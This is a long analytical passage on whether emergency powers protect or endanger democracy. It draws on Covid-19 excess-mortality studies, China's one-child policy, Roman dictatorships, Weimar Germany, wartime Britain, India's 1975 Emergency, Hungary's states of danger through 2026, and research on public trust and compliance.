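### Regime type and the hidden dead

Early in the pandemic, many observers thought autocracies were doing better. China built a hospital in Wuhan in about ten days and confined tens of millions of people to their homes, while thousands died in Italy and the United States. Several researchers found that democracies waited for more deaths before imposing strict measures and reported higher death rates. This is the strongest evidence for the efficacy premise, and the finding that democracies were slower to act still looks sound.

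The finding about deaths is unreliable because it depended on official figures. Countries counted Covid-19 deaths in different ways, and some governments concealed them. Researchers have since turned to excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected from previous years. Governments find this harder to fake. Each death appears in many independent registers, so manipulating the national total would require a lot of coordination, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute.

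The change of measure matters a lot. Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, used the Economist's estimates of excess deaths up to September 2021 for as many as 175 countries. They divided countries at the midpoint of V-Dem's index of electoral democracy. The first two columns below show the averages they reported, in deaths per 100,000 people, and the third column is the sum of the first two.

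| Countries | Officially reported | Unreported | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More democratic | 116 | 51 | About 167 |
| More autocratic | 39 | 152 | About 191 |

Democracies had three times as many deaths as non-democracies according to official figures, but slightly fewer according to the estimates. In Belarus, excess deaths during the first year of the pandemic were about 14 times the official Covid-19 toll, according to an analysis of hacked government records. In Tanzania, where the president declared the country free of the virus in May 2020, the estimated death toll is more than a thousand times the official figure.

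Poor countries also miss deaths because they do few tests and keep incomplete records. Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, tried to account for this by adjusting for income, government effectiveness, infection rates and vaccination. Their more reliable sample covers 93 countries from March 2020 to December 2021. The gap between excess and official deaths was still 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people per month larger in the most autocratic countries than in the most democratic ones. In a country of 50 million, that difference would come to about 6,350 more unreported deaths each month. Neumayer and Plümper can't prove that any particular government falsified its figures, although they make an exception for Belarus.

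It is less clear that democracies saved more lives. In Neumayer and Plümper's smaller sample, democracies had lower excess mortality, but the result was only marginally significant, and it was not significant in a larger sample of 158 countries. Knutsen and Kolvani found no clear overall link, but democracies had fewer deaths than autocracies among countries with high state capacity, meaning an effective administration that can carry out its policies. The model behind the Economist's estimates used measures of democracy among its 121 inputs, which could bias the correlation in either direction.

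Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, report a stronger result for 80 countries in 2020. Each extra point on a ten-point democracy index was associated with about 222 fewer excess deaths per million people, against an average of 923. But only 10 of the 80 countries were authoritarian, and the index also measures effective government and democratic political culture, which includes public confidence in democratic institutions. Political culture had the strongest association, with 327 fewer deaths per million for each point. A suspension would more directly affect the score for elections and pluralism, where each point was associated with only 76 fewer.

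These studies of the pandemic give little support to the premise that concentrated power saves lives, but they don't establish the opposite. Taiwan, New Zealand and Norway kept deaths low under democratic government, and China did so for two years under autocracy. The studies' data all end before December 2022, when China abruptly abandoned its restrictions while many of its oldest people were not fully vaccinated. Most outside estimates of the deaths that followed exceed a million. The government at first reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals.

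State capacity seems to matter more consistently than the type of regime, and a country can build it without concentrating power, for example by training contact tracers and stocking hospitals. *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats*, an essay on lessons from the past thousand years, lists as one option investing in the capacity to prevent disasters while strictly limiting emergency powers.

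### Rulers who silence their critics

Hiding deaths from a pandemic can lead to more deaths. Neumayer and Plümper argue that a low official toll makes people feel safe, so they take fewer precautions, and encourages governments to keep restrictions looser than they should be, both of which help the virus spread faster.

Local officials may also deceive a ruler. If they expect punishment for an outbreak, they have a reason to conceal it and, as with pollution in China, the people who could expose them may be too frightened to speak. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues about patients with an illness resembling SARS. Ginsburg and Versteeg observe that in a pandemic, both information and the capacity to respond are spread across a country. A leader who sidelines other institutions therefore loses some of the people best placed to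 notice a mistake.

The best-known version of this argument is the economist Amartya Sen's claim that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people. Local officials had reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain based on these reports. Mao dismissed the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, after Peng criticised the policy in 1959.

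The evidence from Covid-19 is more mixed. Countries that restricted the media more reported fewer deaths, and Edgell and colleagues suspect this is because their governments could hide deaths. But the same correlation appeared when they used excess mortality, which should have removed most of the effect of hiding. The excess mortality figures covered just 63 countries, none of them in sub-Saharan Africa, so this result may come from the sample. Free speech was not enough by itself to keep deaths low. American and Brazilian journalists contradicted false claims about the virus by presidents Trump and Bolsonaro, and both countries still had very high death tolls.

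### The one-child policy

China's leaders also came to share Hardin and Heilbroner's fear of overpopulation, and they could act on it with few constraints. In 1957 the economist Ma Yinchu, then president of Peking University, had called for birth control to slow population growth. The Communist Party denounced him, he lost his post in 1960, and for much of the next two decades few people in China dared to study population. When the leadership took up the subject in the late 1970s, it had few experienced demographers to consult.

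The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has shown how much influence went instead to a group led by Song Jian, a missile scientist who had learned of European work on the mathematics of population control. Song's group calculated that if women kept having three children each, China would have more than four billion people by 2080. There was little reason to assume they would, because fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman to fewer than three during the 1970s, under an earlier and often heavy-handed campaign for later marriage and smaller families.

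At a conference in December 1979, Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a provincial party school in China, objected that a one-child rule would leave old people in the countryside with too few children to support them. The leadership went ahead the following year. In 1983 alone, officials had doctors perform about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them coerced.

Scholars still dispute how much China's one-child policy slowed population growth. The government has credited it with preventing 400 million births. Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang rejected that figure in 2013, arguing that most of the fall in fertility came before the policy and that economic development would have lowered fertility further without it. The demographer Daniel Goodkind replied in 2017 that, judging by comparable countries, China's population in 2015 would have been 360 to 520 million larger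 without the birth restrictions it had imposed since 1971.

Even if Goodkind is right, the policy may have failed the necessity test, because some evidence suggests that milder measures would have averted the danger. Thailand relied mainly on voluntary family planning, and its fertility fell from more than five children per woman around 1970 to about two by the early 1990s. In 1985 Liang got permission to try a two-child rule, with late marriage and a gap between births, in Yicheng county. Between the 1982 and 2000 censuses, the county's population grew more slowly than China's as a whole. One rural county can't show whether a two-child rule would have worked nationwide, but the government could have run such trials before 1980.

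India made a similar mistake but corrected it much sooner. During the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, Indira Gandhi's government jailed opponents and censored the press. Officials sterilised about eight million people in one year, many against their will. Gandhi then called an election and lost it in March 1977, partly because of the sterilisations, and the programme collapsed.

China's one-child policy lasted until the end of 2015, although by the early 1990s fertility had dropped below the roughly two children per woman that keep a population stable. Officials doubted the low figures, which might otherwise have persuaded the government to drop the penalties for having a second child. They had some reason for doubt, because parents who could be fined or dismissed from their jobs often hid second births, so nobody knew how much of the recorded fall was real.

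## Whether emergency rule ends

India's Emergency lasted 21 months and ended when Indira Gandhi lost an election. The containment premise requires such endings to be fairly dependable. Admirers of emergency powers cite the dictators of the Roman Republic and Britain in the Second World War, while critics cite Germany in 1933. These cases help explain why emergency rule ends or fails to end, but we need statistics to find out how often it damages democracy.

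### Rome's dictators

The Roman Republic normally divided its highest office between two consuls, either of whom could block the other. When an invasion or revolt seemed too dangerous for a divided command, the Senate would ask a consul to name a dictator, who outranked every other official. The consul normally chose someone else and gave him a particular task. The dictator had to step down when he finished the task, or after six months at the latest. Nobody had a clear right to dismiss him early, so Rome relied on the short term, and the custom of respecting it, to contain his power.

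Roman tradition records more than seventy dictatorships between about 500 and 202 BC, and no dictator used the office to take power permanently. The most famous, Cincinnatus, supposedly left his farm, rescued a trapped army and resigned about two weeks later. Machiavelli concluded in his *Discourses on Livy* that dictators did Rome good, because the Romans gave them power lawfully and for a limited time. But this record is less impressive than it looks, because Livy and other historians wrote about the early dictators centuries later and liked stories with a moral. Many dictators also never faced a danger, because the Romans appointed them only to hold an election or perform a religious ceremony.

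The Romans then went 120 years without a dictator. In 82 BC Lucius Cornelius Sulla won a civil war and his army took control of Rome. An assembly then made him dictator, with no time limit, so that he could rewrite the laws. Sulla published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. He also weakened the tribunes, the officials who protected ordinary citizens. He resigned by 79 BC at the latest, but only because he chose to. Other politicians had restored the tribunes' powers by 70 BC.

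Julius Caesar, who also owed his position to an army, became dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, later for ten years, and early in 44 BC for life. A group of senators murdered him soon afterwards. The consul Mark Antony then had the dictatorship abolished, but Caesar's heir Augustus still ruled alone for forty years by collecting the powers of other offices. The dictatorship's six-month limit had worked while soldiers expected to go home after a campaign. By Sulla's time they depended on their general for land and money, and would follow him against the Senate.

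### Article 48 and the Enabling Act

The limits in Germany's 1919 constitution also held at first. Article 48, which Schmitt took as his example, let the president rule by decree unless the Reichstag, or parliament, cancelled the measures. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used it more than 130 times against uprisings and economic crisis. On the night of Hitler's failed putsch in November 1923, Ebert gave executive power to General Hans von Seeckt, the head of the army. Seeckt returned it a few months later, and the republic recovered.

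The German parliament's check on emergency decrees failed in 1930, three years before Hitler took office. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning had no majority for his budget, so President Paul von Hindenburg issued it by decree. The Reichstag voted to cancel the decree, as the constitution allowed. Hindenburg then used a different constitutional power to dissolve the Reichstag, and issued a new version of the decree before voters could elect a new parliament. The Nazis rose from 12 seats to 107 in the election, and the Social Democrats then tolerated Brüning's decrees because they feared something worse. Between 1930 and 1932, the number of laws the Reichstag passed each year fell from 98 to five, while the number of emergency decrees Hindenburg issued rose from five to 66.

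By the time Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Germans were used to government by decree. On 27 February an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag building. The government blamed a Communist plot, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree suspending free speech, free assembly and protection from arbitrary arrest "until further notice". Police arrested thousands of Communists. In March the government asked the Reichstag to pass an Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, including laws that broke the constitution. The act needed a two-thirds majority. The Communist deputies were in prison, in hiding or abroad, and storm troopers crowded the building where the others voted. The act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against.

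The Enabling Act was due to expire on 1 April 1937. Long before that date, the Nazis had banned every other party. Their Reichstag renewed the act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943. The fire decree had no expiry date. Both stayed in force until the Allies defeated Germany in 1945. An expiry date forces a decision about whether to renew emergency powers, but it offers no protection if everyone who decides follows the man who holds them.

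### Britain's wartime Parliament

Hardly anyone in Britain disputed the danger from Germany. On 24 August 1939, a week before Germany invaded Poland, Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act in a single day. The act let ministers make regulations for public safety and the defence of the country, and it would lapse after a year unless both Houses voted to continue it. In May 1940, with German tanks at the Channel coast, Parliament widened the act in one afternoon so that ministers could direct anyone's labour and take control of anyone's property.

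The government sometimes used these powers harshly. It detained well over a thousand people without trial, including a member of Parliament, and banned the Communist newspaper, the *Daily Worker*, for more than a year and a half. The courts did little to restrain it. In 1941 the country's highest court refused to examine whether the home secretary had reasonable grounds for a detention, over a famous dissent by Lord Atkin.

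Parliament also postponed the general election. The House of Commons elected in 1935 could sit for at most five years, so Parliament passed an act in 1940 raising the limit by a year, and did the same every year until 1944. MPs thereby extended their own terms, and nearly all of them belonged to parties in the governing coalition.

But Parliament could still bring down a prime minister. In May 1940, after a failed campaign in Norway, so many Conservatives deserted Neville Chamberlain in a Commons vote that he resigned two days later and Winston Churchill replaced him. Churchill survived a motion of no confidence in July 1942 by 475 votes to 25. By-elections continued, and independents beat government candidates in several of them.

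Britain might have waited longer for an election after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Churchill wanted the coalition to continue until Japan was defeated, which many expected to take another year or more, and he suggested a referendum on extending Parliament's term again. Clement Attlee, the Labour leader, refused, objecting that referendums had too often served Nazism and fascism. The coalition broke up, and in the July election Labour won 393 of the 640 seats. Churchill resigned on the day of the result, about three weeks before Japan surrendered.

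Some of Britain's emergency powers lasted much longer than the Second World War. Detention without trial ended in May 1945, but the new government kept many economic controls and in 1946 began to ration bread, which the wartime government had never done. Identity cards survived until 1952 and meat rationing until 1954.

### India's Emergency and its repair

The Indian case depended far more on one person. On 12 June 1975 a court found Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and annulled her election to parliament. The opposition demanded her resignation and planned mass protests. Late on 25 June the president, acting on her advice, declared an emergency on the ground of "internal disturbance". She told her cabinet the next morning. Strikes and protests had been disrupting the country for more than a year, but the timing suggests that she most wanted to avoid losing office.

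India's constitution at the time required parliament to approve an emergency within two months, but required no further votes to continue it. Parliament approved the 1975 Emergency while many opposition members were in jail. The government detained more than 100,000 people, and in 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that they could not challenge their imprisonment while the Emergency lasted. Parliament also barred judges from reviewing the declaration and twice postponed the general election due in March 1976.

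Gandhi called an election in January 1977 without being forced to. Historians still disagree about her reasons, but a common explanation is that censorship and flattering reports had persuaded her she would win. Her party fell from the 352 seats it had won in 1971 to 154, and she lost her own seat. She ended the Emergency at once. An earlier emergency, which the government had declared in December 1971 for a 13-day war with Pakistan, was still in force more than five years later.

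The new government then amended the constitution to make it harder to repeat what Gandhi had done. Since 1978 an emergency on domestic grounds has required an armed rebellion, and the cabinet must request any emergency in writing. Both houses must approve it within a month by a two-thirds majority of those voting, and again every six months. The government may no longer suspend the right to life and personal liberty, and judges may again review the declaration.

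For decades afterwards no Indian government declared a national emergency, so the amendment seems to have worked, but it didn't prevent all rule by decree. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a comparative study of five countries reports that democracy in India has declined since Narendra Modi took office in 2014. His government has used emergency powers in states the opposition governed, and has issued so many presidential orders that the result, according to the study, is undeclared rule by executive decree.

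### Hungary's successive emergencies

Critics of Hungary's 2020 pandemic law warned that Orbán's powers would have no end. The government ended the first "state of danger", Hungarian law's term for this kind of state of emergency, in June 2020, after three months. But it declared another in November for the second wave of Covid-19, and Hungary then remained in a state of danger until May 2026.

The danger used to justify Hungary's emergency rule changed over time. Horváth (2026), in *Government by Decree*, recounts that by early 2022 the government had lifted most of its pandemic restrictions but kept the emergency. When Russia invaded Ukraine that February, the Hungarian government used the pandemic emergency to issue decrees about the war. In May parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could justify a state of danger, and the government declared one the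 same day. The two emergencies overlapped for a week. Ukraine was the only other European country to declare a constitutional emergency over the war.

Between March 2020 and the end of 2024, the government issued 1,081 emergency decrees, about a third of all its decrees. Horváth counts more than a hundred of them with no discernible connection to the pandemic or the war. According to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026), one later decree banned banks from removing cash machines. Another gave the justice minister full access to the files of a criminal investigation into a youth detention centre.

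Hungary gradually tightened the formal controls on its government's emergency powers. From November 2022, a state of danger lasted only 30 days unless parliament authorised an extension. Under an amendment in force from January 2026, the government could override existing laws only if parliament authorised this for a fixed period by a two-thirds vote (Hetzmann, 2025, *Hungary prepares to implement constitutional amendments limiting emergency powers*). Orbán's party had two-thirds of the seats, so the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, called the new safeguard "largely illusory". Parliament extended the state of danger every six months, most recently in October 2025 by 127 votes to 56.

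Hungary's courts also did little to end emergency rule. The European Commission reports that the Constitutional Court considered 24 challenges to emergency measures in 2025. It rejected nine on formal grounds and dropped the other 15 because the government had already repealed the measures. The court did annul part of an emergency decree on 6 May 2026, but by then Orbán had lost an election.

Hungary held its parliamentary election in April 2026 under the state of danger. András Kádár of the Helsinki Committee had warned that the government could use decrees to redraw electoral districts or restrict free speech, though he did not expect anything so drastic. Telex's *Hungarian Parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025) reports an example he gave from the 2022 campaign, when a decree lifted tax confidentiality so that the prime minister could write to parents who had received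 refunds. The opposition Tisza party nevertheless won the 2026 election clearly, and its leader, Péter Magyar, became prime minister.

Magyar asked the outgoing government to extend the emergency until 31 May because at least 160 legal provisions depended on it, according to XpatLoop's *Extension of Wartime State of Emergency in Hungary Requested by Magyar* (2026). The emergency lapsed on 13 May as scheduled, but four days earlier the new parliament had passed a law that turned emergency decrees into permanent legislation, as Diplomacy & Trade (2026) reported. Daily News Hungary lists capped fuel prices and police powers to close venues linked to organised crime among the measures it kept. Although these rules were introduced as temporary, there is a reasonable case for the law, since an elected parliament voted for it and letting every measure lapse overnight would have caused confusion.

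In 2016 Orbán's government declared a separate emergency, a nationwide "state of crisis caused by mass migration", which has outlasted that government. It allows police to push people back across the border without any legal procedure. ECRE's *AIDA Country Report on Hungary* describes this as a quasi-permanent regime. In September 2026 Magyar's government extended it to the end of the year. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) objects that the conditions that could justify it no longer exist.

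### How much likelier decline becomes

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode while under a state of emergency. The first version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), gave the figure as 59 per cent. Both versions cover the same countries and years, so the exact figure seems to depend on how the analysis was set up.

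Lührmann and Rooney explained their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). The V-Dem project asks more than 3,000 experts to rate the condition of democracy in each country. Its ratings contained 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. They matched these cases with records of declared emergencies and compared the chance of decline with and without an emergency, allowing for economic development, inequality and other influences.

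The 75 per cent increase is on a small risk. Sixty countries over 43 years make at most 2,580 country-years, so 54 declines correspond to about 2 per cent of democracies a year. The true rate must be somewhat higher, since many of these countries became democracies partway through the period. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent without an emergency, it is 3.5 per cent with one. Out of 1,000 democracies under emergency, 965 would get through the year without starting to decline, compared with 980 otherwise.

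The length of the emergency therefore matters. If those yearly risks stayed constant, a five-year emergency would raise the chance of decline from about 10 per cent to 16 per cent, and a twenty-year emergency would raise it from about a third to a half. Decline is broader than the entrenchment counted in the break-even rule, because it includes cases where the country later recovers. However, Good Authority reports that 86 per cent of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. The article has no matching figure for declines without an emergency, so we can't tell whether the emergency made collapse more likely.

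A bigger problem is that failing democracies may declare more emergencies. The first version of the paper compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and can also make it worse. Suppose that 1,000 fragile democracies each have a 5 per cent chance of decline and 1,000 stable ones each have a 1 per cent chance. Emergencies don't change either chance, but the fragile democracies declare more of them. Decline would then be more common among democracies that declared emergencies, even though the emergencies didn't cause it.

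| Democracies | Number declaring an emergency | Declines among those that declared | Declines among those that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fragile | 500 | 25 | 25 |
| 1,000 stable | 100 | 1 | 9 |
| All 2,000 | 600 | 26 (4.3%) | 34 (2.4%) |

In this example, decline is 78 per cent more common under emergencies, even though the emergencies did no harm. Lührmann and Rooney's adjustments for wealth and inequality remove some of this bias but can't remove all of it, because no data set records whether a leader already intends to dismantle democracy.

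Turkey illustrates the difficulty. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan declared an emergency, and his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. The emergency lasted two years, during which a constitutional change gave the presidency extensive permanent powers. *State of Emergency and Democratic Backsliding* (Tortolini 2026) dates the start of Turkey's democratic decline to 2011, five years before the emergency, and concludes that the emergency accelerated it. That seems right, and it suggests that the 75 per cent reflects both harm that emergencies cause and decline that was already under way.

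### Unlawful emergencies

Some governments break their own constitutions during an emergency. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and judged 115, about one in seven, unlawful. It counted an emergency as unlawful if the government had no right to declare it, ignored constitutional limits during it, or kept it going for longer than the constitution allowed.

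Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did. Two other results were less expected. An emergency was more likely to be unlawful if the constitution required a second chamber to approve it. This may be because each extra requirement is another rule that a government in a hurry can break. Bjørnskov and colleagues also found more violations in countries whose constitutions list more grounds for an emergency.

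The pandemic reversed the pattern for democracies. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies in 2020 and 2021 were substantially more likely in democracies, and that stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk. Perhaps democratic governments panicked and overstepped limits that autocrats' constitutions don't contain. An autocrat whose constitution permits almost anything can oppress people lawfully, so the share of emergencies that are unlawful is a poor guide to how much harm emergencies do.

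The one-in-seven figure also does not estimate how often emergency rule becomes entrenched. Nine days of New Zealand's 2020 lockdown were unlawful but ended without lasting damage, whereas the German Reichstag complied with the Enabling Act's terms when it renewed the Act in 1937.

### When emergencies lead to decline

The risk that an emergency harms democracy seems to depend on the kind of danger. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz compared emergencies in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Those declared after natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, but those declared over man-made events at home were. An emergency over protests or terrorism, unlike one over a flood, gives a government powers against people, some of whom oppose it. Abuse was less likely where the highest court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

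IGCC's *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test* is less reassuring about natural disasters. Using data from nearly 100 democracies between the 1970s and 2021, it finds that repeated disasters can cause backsliding, especially where the state is too weak to deal with people's grievances. It attributes this mainly to emergency measures, which are hard to reverse and become a habit. Both findings can be true, because Peltz looked only at consolidated democracies and IGCC focused on repeated disasters. If both are, a rich democracy can probably declare an emergency after one hurricane without much risk, while a poorer one that does so every year may gradually stop being democratic.

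War has similarly uneven effects. *War and Democratic Backsliding* uses data on all conflicts since 1948 and finds lasting damage to democracy only in certain conflicts, including civil wars and a country's first war. In these, democracy weakens as soon as the war starts, continues to weaken for nearly a decade and does not recover. Britain in 1939 was fighting a foreign enemy and had fought many wars before, so its experience may be a poor guide for a young or divided democracy.

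Even where a danger does lead to democratic decline, emergency powers may not be the main cause. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorism could harm democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and a populist style of politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively concludes that the last two are more likely. Refusing to declare an emergency would not prevent the growth of a repressive apparatus, because governments can build surveillance agencies with ordinary laws and budgets, which don't lapse when an emergency ends.

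The five countries in the Israel Democracy Institute's study support the view that emergencies speed up democratic decline. They don't show how often emergencies lead to decline, because the researchers chose countries whose democracies had already declined. The institute accepts that many democracies have come through emergencies intact, and its study includes an emergency that collapsed within hours. On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, banned political activity and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Crowds gathered, parliamentary staff obstructed the troops, and some of the security forces hesitated. The legislators got inside and voted to end martial law, and Yoon later lost office.

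### The ratchet effect

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government, the economist Robert Higgs argued that government expands sharply in a crisis and contracts afterwards, but not to the size it would have had without the crisis. The next crisis then starts from that higher level. Higgs compared this to a ratchet, a wheel that turns in only one direction.

Higgs thought the ratchet held for several reasons. Officials and businesses that benefit from new programmes lobby to keep them, and courts that approve a power in wartime create a precedent for using it in peace. Most importantly, people get used to what the government does and stop objecting. Franklin Roosevelt used a wartime power in peacetime when he closed America's banks during the panic of March 1933. He relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed for the First World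 War and which was still in force more than 14 years after the armistice.

Emergency measures can continue as ordinary law. Hungary converted emergency decrees into statutes, and France ended its state of emergency in 2017 after writing several of the powers into ordinary anti-terrorism law. *From Constitutional Risk Management to Constitutional Risk Management* (Gárdos-Orosz and Burján, 2025) describes how repeated declarations make an exceptional measure normal.

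The ratchet is weaker evidence against emergency powers than it first appears, because government has grown in most rich countries for other reasons too, such as ageing populations and voters' demand for health care and pensions. In Britain, the war accustomed people to high taxes and state planning, but in 1945 voters also chose a party that openly promised to continue both. A power that outlasts a crisis because a majority wants it still counts as contained, as long as a later majority can remove it. Britain eventually ended rationing and abolished identity cards.

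Defenders of suspension often omit one harm, the ratchet effect. Even if a government returns every emergency power on the promised date, it can leave behind agencies, precedents and habits that make the next suspension easier.

### Why some emergencies ended

Expiry dates alone do not explain why some of these emergencies ended. Roman dictators and British ministers held powers that had expiry dates, but so did Hitler in 1933 and Orbán after 2022. *Permanent Emergency* argues that constitutions have an "exit problem", because they specify how an emergency begins much better than how it ends. This is a fair criticism of India's constitution before 1978, but it does not explain why emergency rule continued in Germany, where the law set an end date and the people responsible for enforcing it did not intend to.

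A vote to renew emergency powers is a real check only if the people voting can refuse safely and might want to. British MPs met both conditions in 1940, when many turned against Chamberlain, and Attlee met them in 1945. The German deputies who faced storm troopers in 1933 could not refuse safely. Orbán's deputies could, but they belonged to his party and did not want to. So it matters a great deal whether the opposition stays free and whether the army obeys the law rather than a leader.

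In India and Hungary, elections ended emergency rule after legislatures and courts had failed to. Voters removed leaders who held broad emergency powers and whose parliaments had approved everything they asked for. This gives some support to defenders of suspension, because it suggests that a country can survive a long suspension of other procedures if it keeps competitive elections. But it counts heavily against any suspension that restricts elections or opposition, such as Mittiga's example of disqualifying candidates with a history of climate denial. And India's voters could remove Gandhi only because she decided not to postpone the election a third time.

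Governments can also keep emergency powers more easily when the danger has no clear end. Germany's surrender in May 1945 gave Churchill's opponents an obvious moment to demand an election, and he could not plausibly claim that Germany was still a threat. Orbán faced no such moment because the war in Ukraine went on, and Kádár told Telex that the official view of how dangerous it was for Hungary was "always adjusted to the government's current political interests". A government that took emergency powers against climate change would find them even easier to keep, because the danger will last for decades and nobody will be able to say exactly when it ends.

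## What is lost when the public is bypassed

Even if a government gives up every emergency power on time, it can lose people's willingness to do what it asks, which it will need later. The break-even rule accounts for this loss only if r, the harm done while the government holds its extra powers, also includes damage that continues after those powers end.

"Legitimacy" can mean a government's right to rule or people's belief that it has that right. Mittiga's foundational and contingent legitimacy are both parts of the right itself, while sociologists since Max Weber have more often meant the belief. A government may have the right to close schools even when most parents think it does not, and people who hear only a dictator's propaganda may sincerely believe in his right to rule.

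Public belief in a policy's legitimacy matters because governments cannot force most people to do most things. Police can shut a bar, but they can't watch every living room during a lockdown. Contact tracers depend on people to say honestly whom they have met. A policy that takes decades must also survive changes of government, and if many voters think it was imposed on them, an opposition party can win votes by promising to repeal it. How much is lost therefore depends on the danger. Deflecting an asteroid requires money and engineers but little public cooperation, whereas controlling an epidemic or changing how people heat their homes requires a great deal.

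The argument that bypassing the public reduces cooperation with the government assumes both that it weakens people's belief in the government's right to rule and that weaker belief makes them cooperate less. Most research on cooperation measures trust in government, which is only a rough substitute for that belief, because someone can think a government is incompetent and still accept that it is entitled to govern.

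### Trust and Covid-19

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They estimated infections from deaths, hospital records and antibody surveys, and adjusted for conditions such as season, altitude and income. They then tested whether 28 features of each country's health system, government and society predicted infections. The standard indices of pandemic preparedness did not, but trust did. The estimates imply that if people everywhere had trusted their government as much as Danes do, there would have been about 13 per cent fewer infections worldwide (uncertainty range 6 to 18 per cent), and if they had trusted one another as much as Danes do, about 40 per cent fewer.

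Trust had no clear link with the share of infected people who died, which depended mostly on age. That fits the idea that trust works by changing behaviour, since being careful prevents infections but does not cure them. Bollyky and colleagues warn that their study was not designed to identify causes. People trust each other less in unequal and corrupt countries, which may have had more infections for other reasons. Electoral democracy also had no significant link with infections, so even if trust saved lives, the study doesn't show that democratic procedures created it. The stronger result was for trust between citizens, which ruling by decree does not obviously damage.

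Surveys of individuals suggest a smaller effect. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) combined 67 studies containing nearly 1.5 million observations. Political trust correlated at 0.11 with following the rules and at 0.10 with vaccination, where 1 would be a perfect match. If half of a population trusted the government and half followed the rules, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 55 per cent of the trusting half complied, compared with about 45 per cent of the others. Even small differences in behaviour can matter in an epidemic. If each infected person infects 1.1 others, the epidemic grows, but a 10 per cent cut in transmission lowers that figure to 0.99 and it shrinks.

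A review published in April 2026, *Political trust and health compliance during a health crisis*, counted results instead of averaging them. Of 151 studies, 63 found that the link between trust and compliance was negative, mixed or not significant. The two reviews are compatible because many studies will miss an effect this small.

Trust can also do harm. Devine and colleagues found that Americans who trusted President Trump were less likely to comply or get vaccinated, so trust helps only if the trusted person gives good advice. They also cite research suggesting that governments in high-trust countries imposed strict measures later, which led to more deaths. *Covid-19*, an article on whether high-trust societies did better, describes a study in which infections peaked early in countries with either low or high trust, perhaps because people who trust each other mix more freely.

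Trust in government rose in many countries in spring 2020, as it often does at the start of a crisis, even as governments used emergency powers to restrict daily life with little scrutiny from legislatures. Trust later fell in some countries. *Autonomous and policy-induced behavior change during the COVID-19 pandemic* uses 36 waves of a German survey from April 2020 to April 2022, in which the share of people who found government information credible fluctuated but fell overall, as did the share who thought the restrictions adequate. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that Americans lost trust in both federal and state government, and contrasts this with a survey of more than 10,000 Swedes that found rising trust. A British study described in The Political Quarterly followed the same people through the pandemic and found that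 those who stayed unvaccinated had lost nearly twice as much trust in politicians as those who got vaccinated.

None of this shows that people lost trust because governments had bypassed parliaments. They may have been reacting to the deaths, the length of the restrictions or, in Britain, the news that officials had held parties in Downing Street during lockdown. Researchers need experiments to separate the effect of procedure from other causes.

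### Fair procedures and unwelcome decisions

Many psychologists and political scientists have argued that people will accept a decision they dislike if they think the procedure was fair. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) tested this in 27 experiments in Sweden. In 18 of them, participants read about an imaginary decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools, made by referendum, elected politicians or expert officials. They then said how willing they were to accept it. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and randomly assigned how each class would decide.

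Whether people got the result they wanted affected their acceptance of a decision about twice as much as the procedure did. Losing also made people think the procedure less fair, so surveys that ask only about fairness probably exaggerate how much it matters. Letting citizens vote directly often increased acceptance. But it rarely mattered whether experts or elected politicians had decided, which counts against the claim that people will rebel if a government takes a decision away from parliament.

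This doesn't show that a suspension would be harmless. The participants judged single decisions in a stable democracy. The researchers presented decision by experts as one normal option among several, and they didn't cancel any vote that people had expected. In one classroom experiment, researchers did override a vote by siding with the losing option and making some classes vote again, which made pupils less willing to accept the result. People may react much more strongly to losing a right than to reading that officials settled a question about school rules.

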